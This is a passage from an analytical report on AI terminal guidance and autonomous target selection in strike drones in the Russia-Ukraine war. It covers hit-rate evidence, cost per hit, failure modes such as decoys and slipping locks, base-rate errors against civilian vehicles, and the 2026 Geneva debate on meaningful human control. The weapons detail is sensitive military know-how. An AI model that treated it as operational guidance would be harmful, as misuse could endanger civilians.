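|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | Not given | 10–20% without guidance | Interviews with officers and companies (CSIS) |
| Over 70% "direct hits" by the Bumblebee | Not given | None | Maker's sales pamphlet (The New York Times) |
| 100% for the TFL-1 in trials | 10 | None | Trade report (UAS Vision) |
| About 50% for the TFL-1 in combat | 20 | None | The Nemesis brigade, through the same trade report |
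| Four times as effective | Not given | Inexperienced pilots without guidance | Unidentified data (Forces News) |

None of these is a controlled comparison, in which the same pilots fly with and without guidance against similar targets. The Bumblebee's maker, for example, supplied some of Ukraine's best-run units, which give the drone only to teams on important missions. A high hit rate could therefore be due as much to the crews as to the software.

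Several of the people who supplied the figures also sell the product. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, also founded Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras for FPV drones, and both companies produce FPV drones as well, according to *The Fourth Law* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. He therefore stands to gain from sales of the module, the camera and the aircraft. Schmidt's company could win orders from armies now studying the war. These interests don't make their figures false, but manufacturers have little reason to publicize poor results.

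People with less commercial interest in the drones provide better evidence. Serhii, a pilot and technical consultant in the Khartia brigade, had tested 15 drones with terminal guidance from different makers. He told The New York Times that early Bumblebees needed a professional pilot and that the current one "can fly with a newbie". Aleksandr Lyubimov, a Russian who organises combat-drone exhibitions, studied the Bumblebee in 2025 and concluded that Russia had no effective countermeasure and could not expect one soon. He had no obvious motive to flatter an American product, though he may have wanted to alarm his own side into spending more.

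Ukraine's government probably has the data to settle the matter. Since March 2026 its Defence Ministry has ranked drones by their combat results when deciding what to buy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a comparison of guided and unguided drones, only much cruder figures. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) gives an official total of 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes in 2025. Dividing that by the 3 million FPV drones delivered gives a rough success rate of 27 percent. It is rough because the total includes strikes by reusable bombers, and because the army won't have launched every drone it received.

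On this evidence, terminal guidance very likely raises the hit rate near jammers, and inexperienced pilots gain the most. Their hit rate could plausibly triple. For a good crew, an increase of up to 50% seems more realistic, though nobody has yet shown even that in a proper test.

### The cost of a hit

The case for buying the modules doesn't depend on the larger claims. If every drone is lost whether it hits or misses, then

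cost per hit = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ hit rate.

If a drone costs $500, close to Jajcay's figure for the materials in a radio sortie, and the hit rate is 30 percent, each hit costs $1,667 (500 ÷ 0.30). If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 80 percent, each hit costs $750 (600 ÷ 0.80), less than half as much.

The second calculation is a best case, because it uses an 80 percent hit rate, the top of the range that CSIS reports. At the 50 percent that the Nemesis brigade reported, a hit costs $1,200, still over a quarter less than without the module. The module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 30 percent to just over 36 percent. UAS Vision describes the TFL-1 as costing well under a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, which implies a drone priced above $1,000. For a $1,000 drone, the module would pay for itself at a hit rate of 33 percent.

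An army can therefore be right to buy even if the improvement is less than fourfold. It would also save on training, which the calculation leaves out. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes months to master. UAS Vision repeats a claim that new operators can learn the TFL-1 in about ten seconds, but that can only refer to working the switch.

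The sum also leaves out the cost of hitting the wrong thing.

### Lost locks, bad light, decoys and wrong objects

Soldiers who work with these weapons are often less enthusiastic about them than the manufacturers are. A captain in the Khartia brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons failed easily, could do only a few things and were usually less accurate than a drone flown by a skilled pilot.

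The software can lose its lock if smoke or a tree hides the target, or if the target's appearance in the picture changes too much for the tracker to match it. A pilot with a working link can then take over and try again, but without a link the drone will most likely miss. NORDA's tests in western Ukraine avoided most of these difficulties because they took place in daylight over open fields, with a single slow vehicle in constant view and no power lines or branches in the way.

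Darkness and bad weather limit the camera. The Bumblebee had no night camera in 2025, so crews could use it only by day, although its makers planned one for the next version. Thermal cameras help with darkness but raise the price of a cheap drone. Fog, rain and snow also degrade the infrared sensors that work at night, according to CSIS.

Decoys cause a different kind of failure, because they usually work before the lock. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and imitation guns. If the pilot marks an inflatable tank, the software will follow it and the drone will destroy it. CSIS is inconsistent about whether AI helps. In its summary, it credits recognition software with countering decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys that confuse both algorithms and operators as an unsolved problem. The second account seems more accurate, because developers have to keep retraining the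 software as the enemy changes its disguises.

The most serious failure is a lock that moves to another object, as might happen with Mex's self-adjusting system when two vehicles are close together. The drone could then switch from a military truck to the civilian van behind it and kill people whom no one chose to attack, whereas a lost lock wastes a few hundred dollars.

Nobody seems to have published a count of such errors, and crews may not always know when they have made one. If jamming cuts the video as well as the control signal, the pilot doesn't see the last seconds of the flight. The crew at Borysivka knew which wall their drone had hit only because a second drone was filming.

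## From completing an attack to choosing the target

The fifth premise of the argument is that armies that let machines finish attacks will eventually let them choose targets too. Software can choose a target by accident if its lock slips from a military truck to the van behind it, but engineers can also write software to choose targets deliberately.

Terminal guidance follows only a target that a human has marked. Some newer software also suggests targets by scanning the video and labelling whatever it recognises as a truck or a tank, but a human still has to pick one. In both cases, a human has seen the object on a screen and selected it.

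Software can end up choosing the target when it re-acquires one it has lost. Suppose a human marks a truck for attack, the truck drives under some trees, and a different truck comes out on the far side. A program that tracks one particular vehicle should break off the attack, but one that looks for the nearest object of the same kind will attack the second truck, which the human didn't select.

Other software also searches for the target and selects it. A human gives the drone an area and a target profile, which is a sensor pattern such as the shape of a tank, and the drone attacks anything there that matches the profile. No human sees the target beforehand.

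### The evidence that drones have chosen targets

A drone's software may be able to search for targets, and its maker may advertise this ability, even if no army has ever used it. In several of the best-known cases, there is little evidence of actual use.

| Weapon | Most advanced function anyone has claimed | Evidence of that function in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 (Libya, 2020) | Searching | Weak: no identified attack, and the maker denies it |
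| Saker Scout (Ukraine, 2023) | Searching | Weak: the maker's word |
| Ten quadcopters (near Chasiv Yar, 2024) | Searching | Weak: one developer's account |
| Lancet (Russia, from 2023) | Following | Moderate |
| V2U (Russia, 2025) | Searching | Disputed: it may only follow |
| Hornet (Ukraine, 2026) | Searching | Weak, though good evidence that it proposes |
| Molniya (Zaporizhzhia, 2026) | Searching at a site humans chose | Fairly strong, but from one side |
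| Unnamed Ukrainian drone (Crimea, 2026) | Searching | Moderate: a former minister's statement |

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces fighting for Libya's government had used armed drones and weapons such as the Kargu-2 to hunt down retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the Kargu-2 had a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no link to an operator. But it did not identify an attack in which software had chosen the target, and STM, the manufacturer, has said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The panel may have been describing a mode that the weapon had but nobody used.

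In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked some of them without a human operator, on a small scale. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this.

In June 2026 the same magazine published a more dramatic claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions with no link to anyone and orders to attack whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near the town of Chasiv Yar and notes that Ukraine has not officially confirmed it. Crews who later flew other drones over the area found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls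 Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. Even if he is right, those hits account for perhaps three of the ten drones.

Russia's Lancet introduced machine vision in 2023 for a more modest purpose. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in 2025 that drones of this type could home in on a target after losing their link but could not tell targets apart by themselves. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U, a newer Russian strike drone, could search for and select targets, but an analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described its machine vision as "a self-guiding warhead". The V2U's Nvidia computer can run either kind of program, so finding the computer in the wreckage doesn't show whether the drone could select targets.

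### Hunting mode on the Hornet

The Hornet is harder to classify, because people who know it describe it differently. An officer in Ukraine's Azov corps told TWZ, in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that intelligence staff say which type of vehicle and cargo matters most, each unit takes a section of road, and the Hornet and similar drones fly there in "hunting mode". The software can recognise a vehicle and attack it without an operator. The officer said that corps policy leaves the decision "exclusively" to the operator, but also said, less firmly, that a person "usually" makes it.

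*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) likewise describes a drone that proposes targets by labelling what its software detects on the operator's screen, and the operator picks one. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source close to the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, who said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. However, the source was discussing another of its drones, the Bumblebee, and the company's position does not rule out that its software could make such selection possible.

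Little evidence supports claims that the Hornet attacks without human approval. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* relies on footage from social media, which cannot show whether a person or the software chose the truck. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the manufacturer declined to comment on the software's role in the decision to strike, and that the Ukrainian army did not reply to questions about it.

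Shumlianskyi also reports cases in which a Hornet switched targets and attacked infantry. The software may have made the switch by itself, but an operator could also have done it over a satellite link.

Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, went further in July. According to Фещук (2026), writing for Russian state media in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, he said that the Americans had handed both the choice of target and its destruction to program code, which might hit a bus full of children. By October, he was quoted in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) as saying that the Hornet had preset recognition routines and no "smart AI". The two statements are compatible, since a simple routine can also select a target. But Kuzyakin designs drones for Russia's side, and neither article gives evidence that Ukrainian operators had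 stopped approving targets.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

The strongest evidence comes from the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia where a Russian drone killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes what Ukrainian investigators found. The drone was a Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. Its computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain pictures it used to stay on course, and code showing which objects it had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. Meduza adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal.

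The lack of an antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need one either. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Since the V2U carries the same kind of computer, the code is better evidence, but apparently only the Ukrainian side has examined it. Reporters saw wreckage from two other drones, but Meduza points out that the published account does not cover the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

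Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The software did not select the three people, though. The drone was apparently heading for the tanks when it failed to steer around a nearby building, The Insider reports. It failed at flying rather than recognition, and drone-racing researchers are working on obstacle avoidance.

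Ukraine has also gone beyond terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, who lost his post as defence minister in the summer of 2026, said that Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reported that the drone was not in mass production. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these tests. Outside the war, a Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it with the help of a map drawn by a human, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). That demonstrates a capability but is not evidence about combat. The 2026 cases make out of date CSIS's 2025 assessment that autonomy was "not yet present" on Ukraine's battlefield.

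Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) claimed that a group of Ukrainian drones made tactical decisions together. Software can decide when and how to attack a target that a human has already chosen.

There is evidence from other recent wars that software has proposed targets, but little or none that drones have selected them. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had listed tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender used data about people rather than a drone's camera, but the case suggests that human approval may involve very little scrutiny. According to Small Wars Journal, AI assisted with targeting in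 the 2026 war with Iran while humans kept the final decision, but that account describes American practice in general and does not check individual strikes. No public account from Sudan seems to show a drone choosing its own target.

### Five military vehicles among 200 civilian ones

Software that searches a road will see many more things than it should attack. Suppose the road carries 5 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones. The software detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 percent of the civilian ones for military. On average it makes

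5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct selections

and

200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong ones.

Almost half the vehicles it selects are civilian, even though it classifies 98 percent of civilian vehicles correctly. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common each kind of vehicle is. A small error rate applied to a large number of civilian vehicles produces about as many selections as a high detection rate applied to a few military ones. The same software does much better or worse on other roads:

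| Civilian vehicles (with 5 military) | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 4.75 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 4.75 | 4 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 4.75 | 40 | 89% |

A success rate from a test range with no civilian traffic is therefore a poor guide to how the software would perform on a public road. Detecting more of the military vehicles would help little. Even if the software found all 5, 44 percent of its selections on the road with 200 civilian vehicles would be wrong. To reduce that share to 1 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.024 percent, or one civilian vehicle in 4,200.

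These error rates are invented, because no manufacturer seems to publish real ones. Real errors would also come in clusters. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for an army truck, it will probably make the same mistake with every van of that model.

An operator who checks each proposal can remove most of the errors. Rejecting nine in ten of the wrong proposals and none of the correct ones would reduce the 4 wrong selections to 0.4, while rejecting only half of the wrong ones would leave 2. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. His claim is too strong if operators still catch some mistakes, but the pressure he describes is a good reason to measure how many they catch.

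Sometimes the camera can't show what is needed to choose a target. The Azov officer's intelligence staff ask for particular cargo, which is usually hidden inside the truck. He said supplies travel in trucks far from the front, in cars closer to it, and finally in a soldier's backpack. A car carrying ammunition may look exactly like one carrying a family.

### Tanks, soldiers and people who surrender

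According to CSIS, software can recognise military equipment at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. People are much harder to recognise, partly because they are small. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and its field of view is 60 degrees, an object 1 metre wide takes up about 5.5 pixels at 300 metres. At that distance, a 7-metre tank is almost 40 pixels long, a person half a metre wide is about 3 pixels wide, and a raised hand is less than 1 pixel wide. At 30 metres the hand is 5 or 6 pixels wide, but a drone flying at 100 km/h is then about one second from impact.

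A sharper camera would make small targets easier to see, but interpreting the image would still be a problem. A tank is recognizable from any angle, and civilians don't drive them. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on their role and conduct. A medic and a rifleman may wear the same jacket, and a farmer may carry a tool that looks like a rifle from above. A soldier can also become protected instantly by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, without any change in clothing or equipment.

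A surrendering soldier may raise both hands, wave a cloth, lie face down or walk slowly towards the enemy, and a wounded soldier may be unable to do any of these. To train a drone to recognise surrender, engineers would need many drone pictures of each of these actions, along with pictures of soldiers who only look as if they are surrendering. Artificial images could partly replace real ones. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality. Such training should work well for recognising a propane tank, which has a fixed shape, but less well for recognising surrender.

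A pilot sees no more detail in the video than the software does, but can turn the drone away when in doubt. A programmer could make the software equally cautious, but it would then let many real soldiers go. Soldiers who learned which gesture made the drone turn away would also have a reason to fake it. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters apparently had no such caution, since he described their operation as "everything it sees will be killed". This is a practical problem in a war where a soldier may see only drones until the moment of surrender, as one captured Russian put it in the CSIS study.

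### Reasons to let software choose

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let software choose the target when the link fails before the pilot has seen one. Some interceptors already let software decide whether to attack if the link is lost. Lange (2026) explains in *The Three Developments Pushing Autonomy in UAVs* that the software locks onto an enemy drone once it is confident enough in its detection. The pilot can then start terminal guidance, but the software starts it if the connection has failed.

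Interceptors are an unusually easy case, however. The sky is less cluttered than the ground, and Russia builds only a few kinds of long-range drone, so the software has few shapes to learn. The targets carry no people, and a head-on interception leaves a pilot only seconds to react.

The two armies have responded differently to jamming when attacking targets on the ground. The Azov corps fitted Starlink and other links to its drones, and its operators approve attacks up to 250 kilometres away. A corps officer told TWZ that electronic warfare made up only about 10 percent of the effort to stop drones, alongside nets, shotguns and interceptors. Russia, which had lost nearly all its access to Starlink, sent drones without antennas to Zaporizhzhia. Two examples can't establish the cause, but they suggest that jamming leads an army to let machines select targets mainly when it has no other working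 link.

Ukraine is also short of pilots. It is heavily outnumbered, and CSIS describes its aim of replacing soldiers with machines as an existential necessity. But pilots spend most of their time flying and watching, and software can do both without choosing the target. A Hornet cruising at 110 km/h takes about 109 minutes to fly 200 kilometres. If an operator spends one minute approving each attack, ten drones need ten minutes of human attention. Letting the software choose would save only those ten minutes, so the shortage of pilots is a much better argument for software that proposes targets for a person to approve than for software that attacks by itself. The exception is when a large group of drones all find targets at once.

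Soldiers can be taken off the battlefield and still make the targeting decisions. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people steered the robots remotely.

Rivalry may push armies further towards letting drones choose targets. Small Wars Journal warns that if one side fields groups of drones that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. In an interview cited in razomua.media's *Fedorov khoche shchob frontova kil zona sporozhnila vid lyudey*, Fedorov called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said they would protect the countries that had them. He had earlier set a goal of putting machine vision and AI on all front-line drones, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, although that goal would also cover drones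 that only follow a target a human has marked. In 2026 both armies tested drones that select targets, which is consistent with a race. But no public evidence shows that either started because the other had, and if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine was already experimenting in 2024.

Some experts argue on humanitarian grounds that weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb can't detect what it is about to hit. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is shelling the same place, but much weaker when the alternative is the same drone with an operator who has a working link. It also assumes that the people who choose the place want to spare civilians, and the attackers in Zaporizhzhia had chosen a petrol station.

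### Reasons to keep the human

The Azov officer said the corps kept the operator because it did not want to rely too much on AI. Russian crews had already painted trucks in zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, apparently to confuse the software that recognizes vehicles. Nobody has shown that the paint works, but it costs far less than a drone. Shumlianskyi also reports misses in which the Hornet's automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles.

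Armies also object to wasting drones on the wrong targets, but the expense may not restrain them much. A Hornet costs less than €5,000 by one analyst's estimate. On the road with 200 civilian vehicles, where 46 percent of selections are wrong, an army would spend about €9,200 for each military vehicle selected correctly. That could still be worthwhile if the vehicle is a tanker carrying several tonnes of fuel. The calculation leaves out the civilians in the other vehicles, and an army that ignored them would have little financial reason to stop using the drones.

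Responsibility is a more serious obstacle for a commander who expects to be held accountable for mistakes. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no link may leave no operator's log or video, so investigators would struggle to work out why it attacked. This lack of records also makes such a drone attractive to a commander who wants to avoid accountability.

The risk of friendly fire may explain where the tests have taken place. Both armies drive some of the same vehicles, and near the front their soldiers can be a few hundred metres apart, so a drone that attacks anything shaped like a truck endangers its own side. Apart from the unconfirmed attack near Chasiv Yar, the known tests took place in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, well away from the attacker's own troops. But towns and roads behind the enemy's lines have far more civilian traffic than the front, so a drone that selects the wrong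 target there is more likely to kill civilians.

The Hornet is the best test so far of whether letting drones finish attacks leads to letting them choose targets. Azov has software that can do both, thousands of possible targets and a strong military reason to hit them quickly, but according to its officer, a human still approves each strike. This is evidence that the first step doesn't automatically lead to the second. However, only a policy prevents Azov from taking the second step, and a commander could change that policy without changing the drone.

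## Meaningful human control tested on small strike drones

The Azov corps has an operator approve each strike, but an approval can come after an hour of watching a road or two seconds after a label appears on a screen. For more than a decade, campaigners and diplomats have tried to agree on what the operator must know and be able to do for an approval to count as "meaningful human control", their best-known phrase for the standard.

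Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Its starting view was that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, or for a person to press a fire button because a computer suggested it, without understanding the situation. By 2016 the group had set out what such control requires. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. A human has to judge and act in time, with some possibility of intervening, and somebody has to be accountable.

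In an ordinary attack, people decide when and where to use force. With the weapons described in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), they decide only that an attack should happen, and software searching with a target profile determines when and where. The group's *Target profiles* (2020) calls the period and area in which this happens an "envelope" of time and space. The larger the envelope, the less the user can know about what will be inside it.

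The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to keep the envelope small. It proposes limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an attack, which includes the number of times the weapon may strike. It sets no figures for any of them. A little arithmetic shows why the limits would matter. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, at an average of λ a minute, the chance that at least one arrives within t minutes is

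1 − e^(−λt).

On a road with one civilian vehicle a minute, the chance is 26 percent in 18 seconds and almost 100 percent in ten minutes. On a farm track with two an hour, it is 1 percent in 18 seconds and 28 percent in ten minutes. Where traffic is evenly spread, doubling the area doubles λ, which raises the risk as much as doubling the time.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

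States discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) decides by consensus. The group's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep these weapons within the law. "Context-appropriate" meant that the amount of control could vary with the weapon and the situation.

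The draft adopted much of the Red Cross's list. States were to limit the targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. They were also to ensure that the weapon could be deactivated in time or would disable itself. Another clause dealt with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

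At the group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a human had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one kind of control an army might need. Pakistan objected that if "human" described only the judgment, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both words for much the same reason.

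The group adopted its report by consensus that week, with the words in the new order. Accounts differ on how far the rest of the text shrank. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, in den Bosch said that the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The difference might matter legally, for instance because human rights law may also apply in war, but it has little effect on whether a drone may hit a particular truck.

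Human Rights Watch also reports that Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of ethical considerations and of references to design and development, both of which were in the December draft. The group also cut predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which were in a 2024 version and again in one from June 2026, but not in the December draft.

The new word order makes it easier for a state to describe a limit set before launch as "control". It still requires human judgment, and the old order never required anyone to steer or supervise the weapon continuously. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that in its view the phrase creates no new legal standard and requires no constant direct control. The agreed text isn't a treaty, so a drone pilot has the same legal duties as before.

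### Which drones the September text covers

The agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system contains an exception that the December draft lacked, and this less noticed change matters more for small strike drones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, quotes the description. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, when no human operating the system intervenes. It excludes attacks in which the personnel have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

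In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group" means a particular enemy formation that personnel have identified, not a class of objects, such as tanks, from which the system itself picks. Earlier that week, in another United Nations transcript, Norway had read the exception as applying to an enemy vehicle with a known number plate or a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road, but not to three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield.

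The ordinary FPV drone with terminal guidance falls outside the description because its pilot marks one object. Some lawyers had defined autonomous weapons differently. Heller (2023) counted Russia's Lancet as an autonomous weapon, while describing it as attacking a preselected target.

The Hornet is harder to classify. In den Bosch also said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", and by most accounts the Hornet can choose a truck as a target itself. But when an Azov operator chooses the target, the exception seems to apply. The same aircraft could then count as an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next, depending on whether the operator or the aircraft picked the target.

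Sari raises a different problem with the agreed text, which covers components that merely operate together, whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". A surveillance drone, a server and a strike drone might now count as one autonomous weapon, although none of them could do the whole job alone. States might then have to put the surveillance drone and the server through a legal review meant for weapons.

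### The duties that control is meant to serve

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, including drones that fall outside the description. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that sets out its main duties.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A civilian standing near a tank therefore doesn't automatically make attacking the tank unlawful.

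The treaty also requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A separate article protects anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari breaks the duty to check a target into steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirms that the object about to be hit is of that kind. The last step is the hard one for a machine that searches for targets. Sari writes that even if everyone agrees rocket launchers are lawful targets, that doesn't show that the object on the camera is a launcher and not an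 ice-cream van.

All of these duties fall on people, and the duty to call off an attack can bind only someone who has a chance to notice that something has changed. If jamming cuts the link after target lock, the pilot cannot see a soldier raise his hands. The pilot probably breaks no rule by failing to call off the attack, even though the drone kills a soldier who is surrendering. The legal judgment therefore depends much more on what the pilot should have expected when locking onto the target.

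### Six attacks

People disagree about control partly because they use different tests. Article 36's test requires an informed human judgment about the particular attack and a chance to intervene in time. The Red Cross's test is whether users can anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects in the circumstances of the attack. It told the Geneva meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Israel holds that people can exercise control entirely through decisions and settings made in advance, as long as the use of the weapon complies with the law.

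The table applies the September description and these tests to six attacks. "In advance" means before launch, or before target lock if a pilot flies the drone to the target.

| Attack | Autonomous weapon under the September text? | Article 36's test | Red Cross's test | Control in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked tank, link cut for 18 seconds | No | Half met | Met | Met |
| Civilian enters the frame after the lock | No | Not met without a link | Depends on the place | Met if the pilot had no reason to expect it |
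| Soldier surrenders after the lock | No | Not met without a link | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Lost truck replaced by a similar one | Yes, if the software looks for a replacement | Not met | Not met, unless every truck there is military | Met only if the pilot allowed for it |
| Area search for vehicles | Yes | Not met | Met only under tight limits | Met only if every likely strike is lawful |
| Interceptor against an unmanned drone | No if an operator locks on; probably yes if software does | Met if an operator locks on | Met | Met |

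The attack on the tank is the easiest case among the ground attacks. A tank can't become a civilian object in the 18 seconds a drone needs to reach it after locking on at 500 metres. The pilot has judged this particular attack but can't intervene, so it only half meets Article 36's test. The effects are easy to anticipate if the ground around the tank is empty, because the drone has a small warhead and a single target.

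If a civilian comes into view while the link still works, the pilot has to weigh the attack again. One likely civilian death might not be excessive when the target is a tank about to fire on a village, but it probably would be for a parked motorcycle. If the link is lost, the attack has to be judged by what the pilot could have expected when marking the target. The chance of a civilian vehicle in those 18 seconds was 1 percent on the farm track and 26 percent on the busier road. The same drone and software can be under adequate control in one place but not in the other, which is a good argument for the older term "context-appropriate".

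The surrendering soldier is a worse case than the chance passer-by, because surrender is a foreseeable response to seeing a drone dive at you. Defenders of the weapon are probably right that the law would treat this like artillery, where a shell may also be in the air for half a minute and nobody blames the gunner if someone surrenders during its flight. The comparison is less convincing as an account of control, because the gunner fires at a position, while the pilot has chosen an individual who may be trying to surrender to the drone itself. Waiting to lock on until 100 metres would reduce the unsupervised time to under four seconds, but a portable jammer may already have cut the link by then.

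The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Such a ban might not protect this soldier, because a pilot marked him, which means the drone doesn't count as autonomous under the September text.

A program built to replace a lost truck with a similar one chooses from a class, so it falls within the September description, according to in den Bosch's recorded understanding. The pilot may not know that the program can switch trucks, and one who believes the drone will follow a particular truck has no reason to check the others. An accidental slip from one truck to another is harder to classify. The description depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose, but calling a tracking error a selection would be odd. The distinction hardly matters for control, since nobody has judged the second truck in either case. A manufacturer could deal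 with most such cases by making the drone break off if it loses its target for more than a moment.

An area search for "vehicles" is too broad for the Red Cross, which would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian pickup carrying ammunition may be a lawful target, but only because of how someone is using it, and a camera usually can't show that. A ten-minute search for tanks on a stretch of road closed to civilians might pass, but a search for trucks among 200 civilian vehicles, where nearly half the selections could be wrong, would fail every test in the table. It would fail even Israel's, because an attacker who expects so many wrong selections can't claim to be distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

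Interceptors raise the fewest problems because an unmanned target can't surrender. Apart from falling wreckage, the main concern is hitting crewed aircraft. With the LITAVR, an operator confirms the target, so that attack falls outside the September description. Other interceptors can start the attack by themselves when the link fails. They probably count as lethal autonomous weapons even though the target is unmanned, because an interceptor's explosive could kill the crew of a light aircraft, and in den Bosch said that a system capable of killing stays within the description even when a particular use kills nobody.

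### Whether control before launch is enough

Israel's delegation said people can exercise judgment ahead of time when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Singapore argued for relying on this earlier judgment because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming weapon, too little time for a human to intervene usefully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack.

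There are plenty of precedents. The gunner who fires a Javelin can't call it back. Israel's Harpy, which Sari describes, goes further by finding its own target. It circles over an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air defences and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. China's delegate observed that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their users cannot choose when they engage. If the law permits a mine that may wait months for a target, it is hard to see why it should prohibit 18 seconds of homing.

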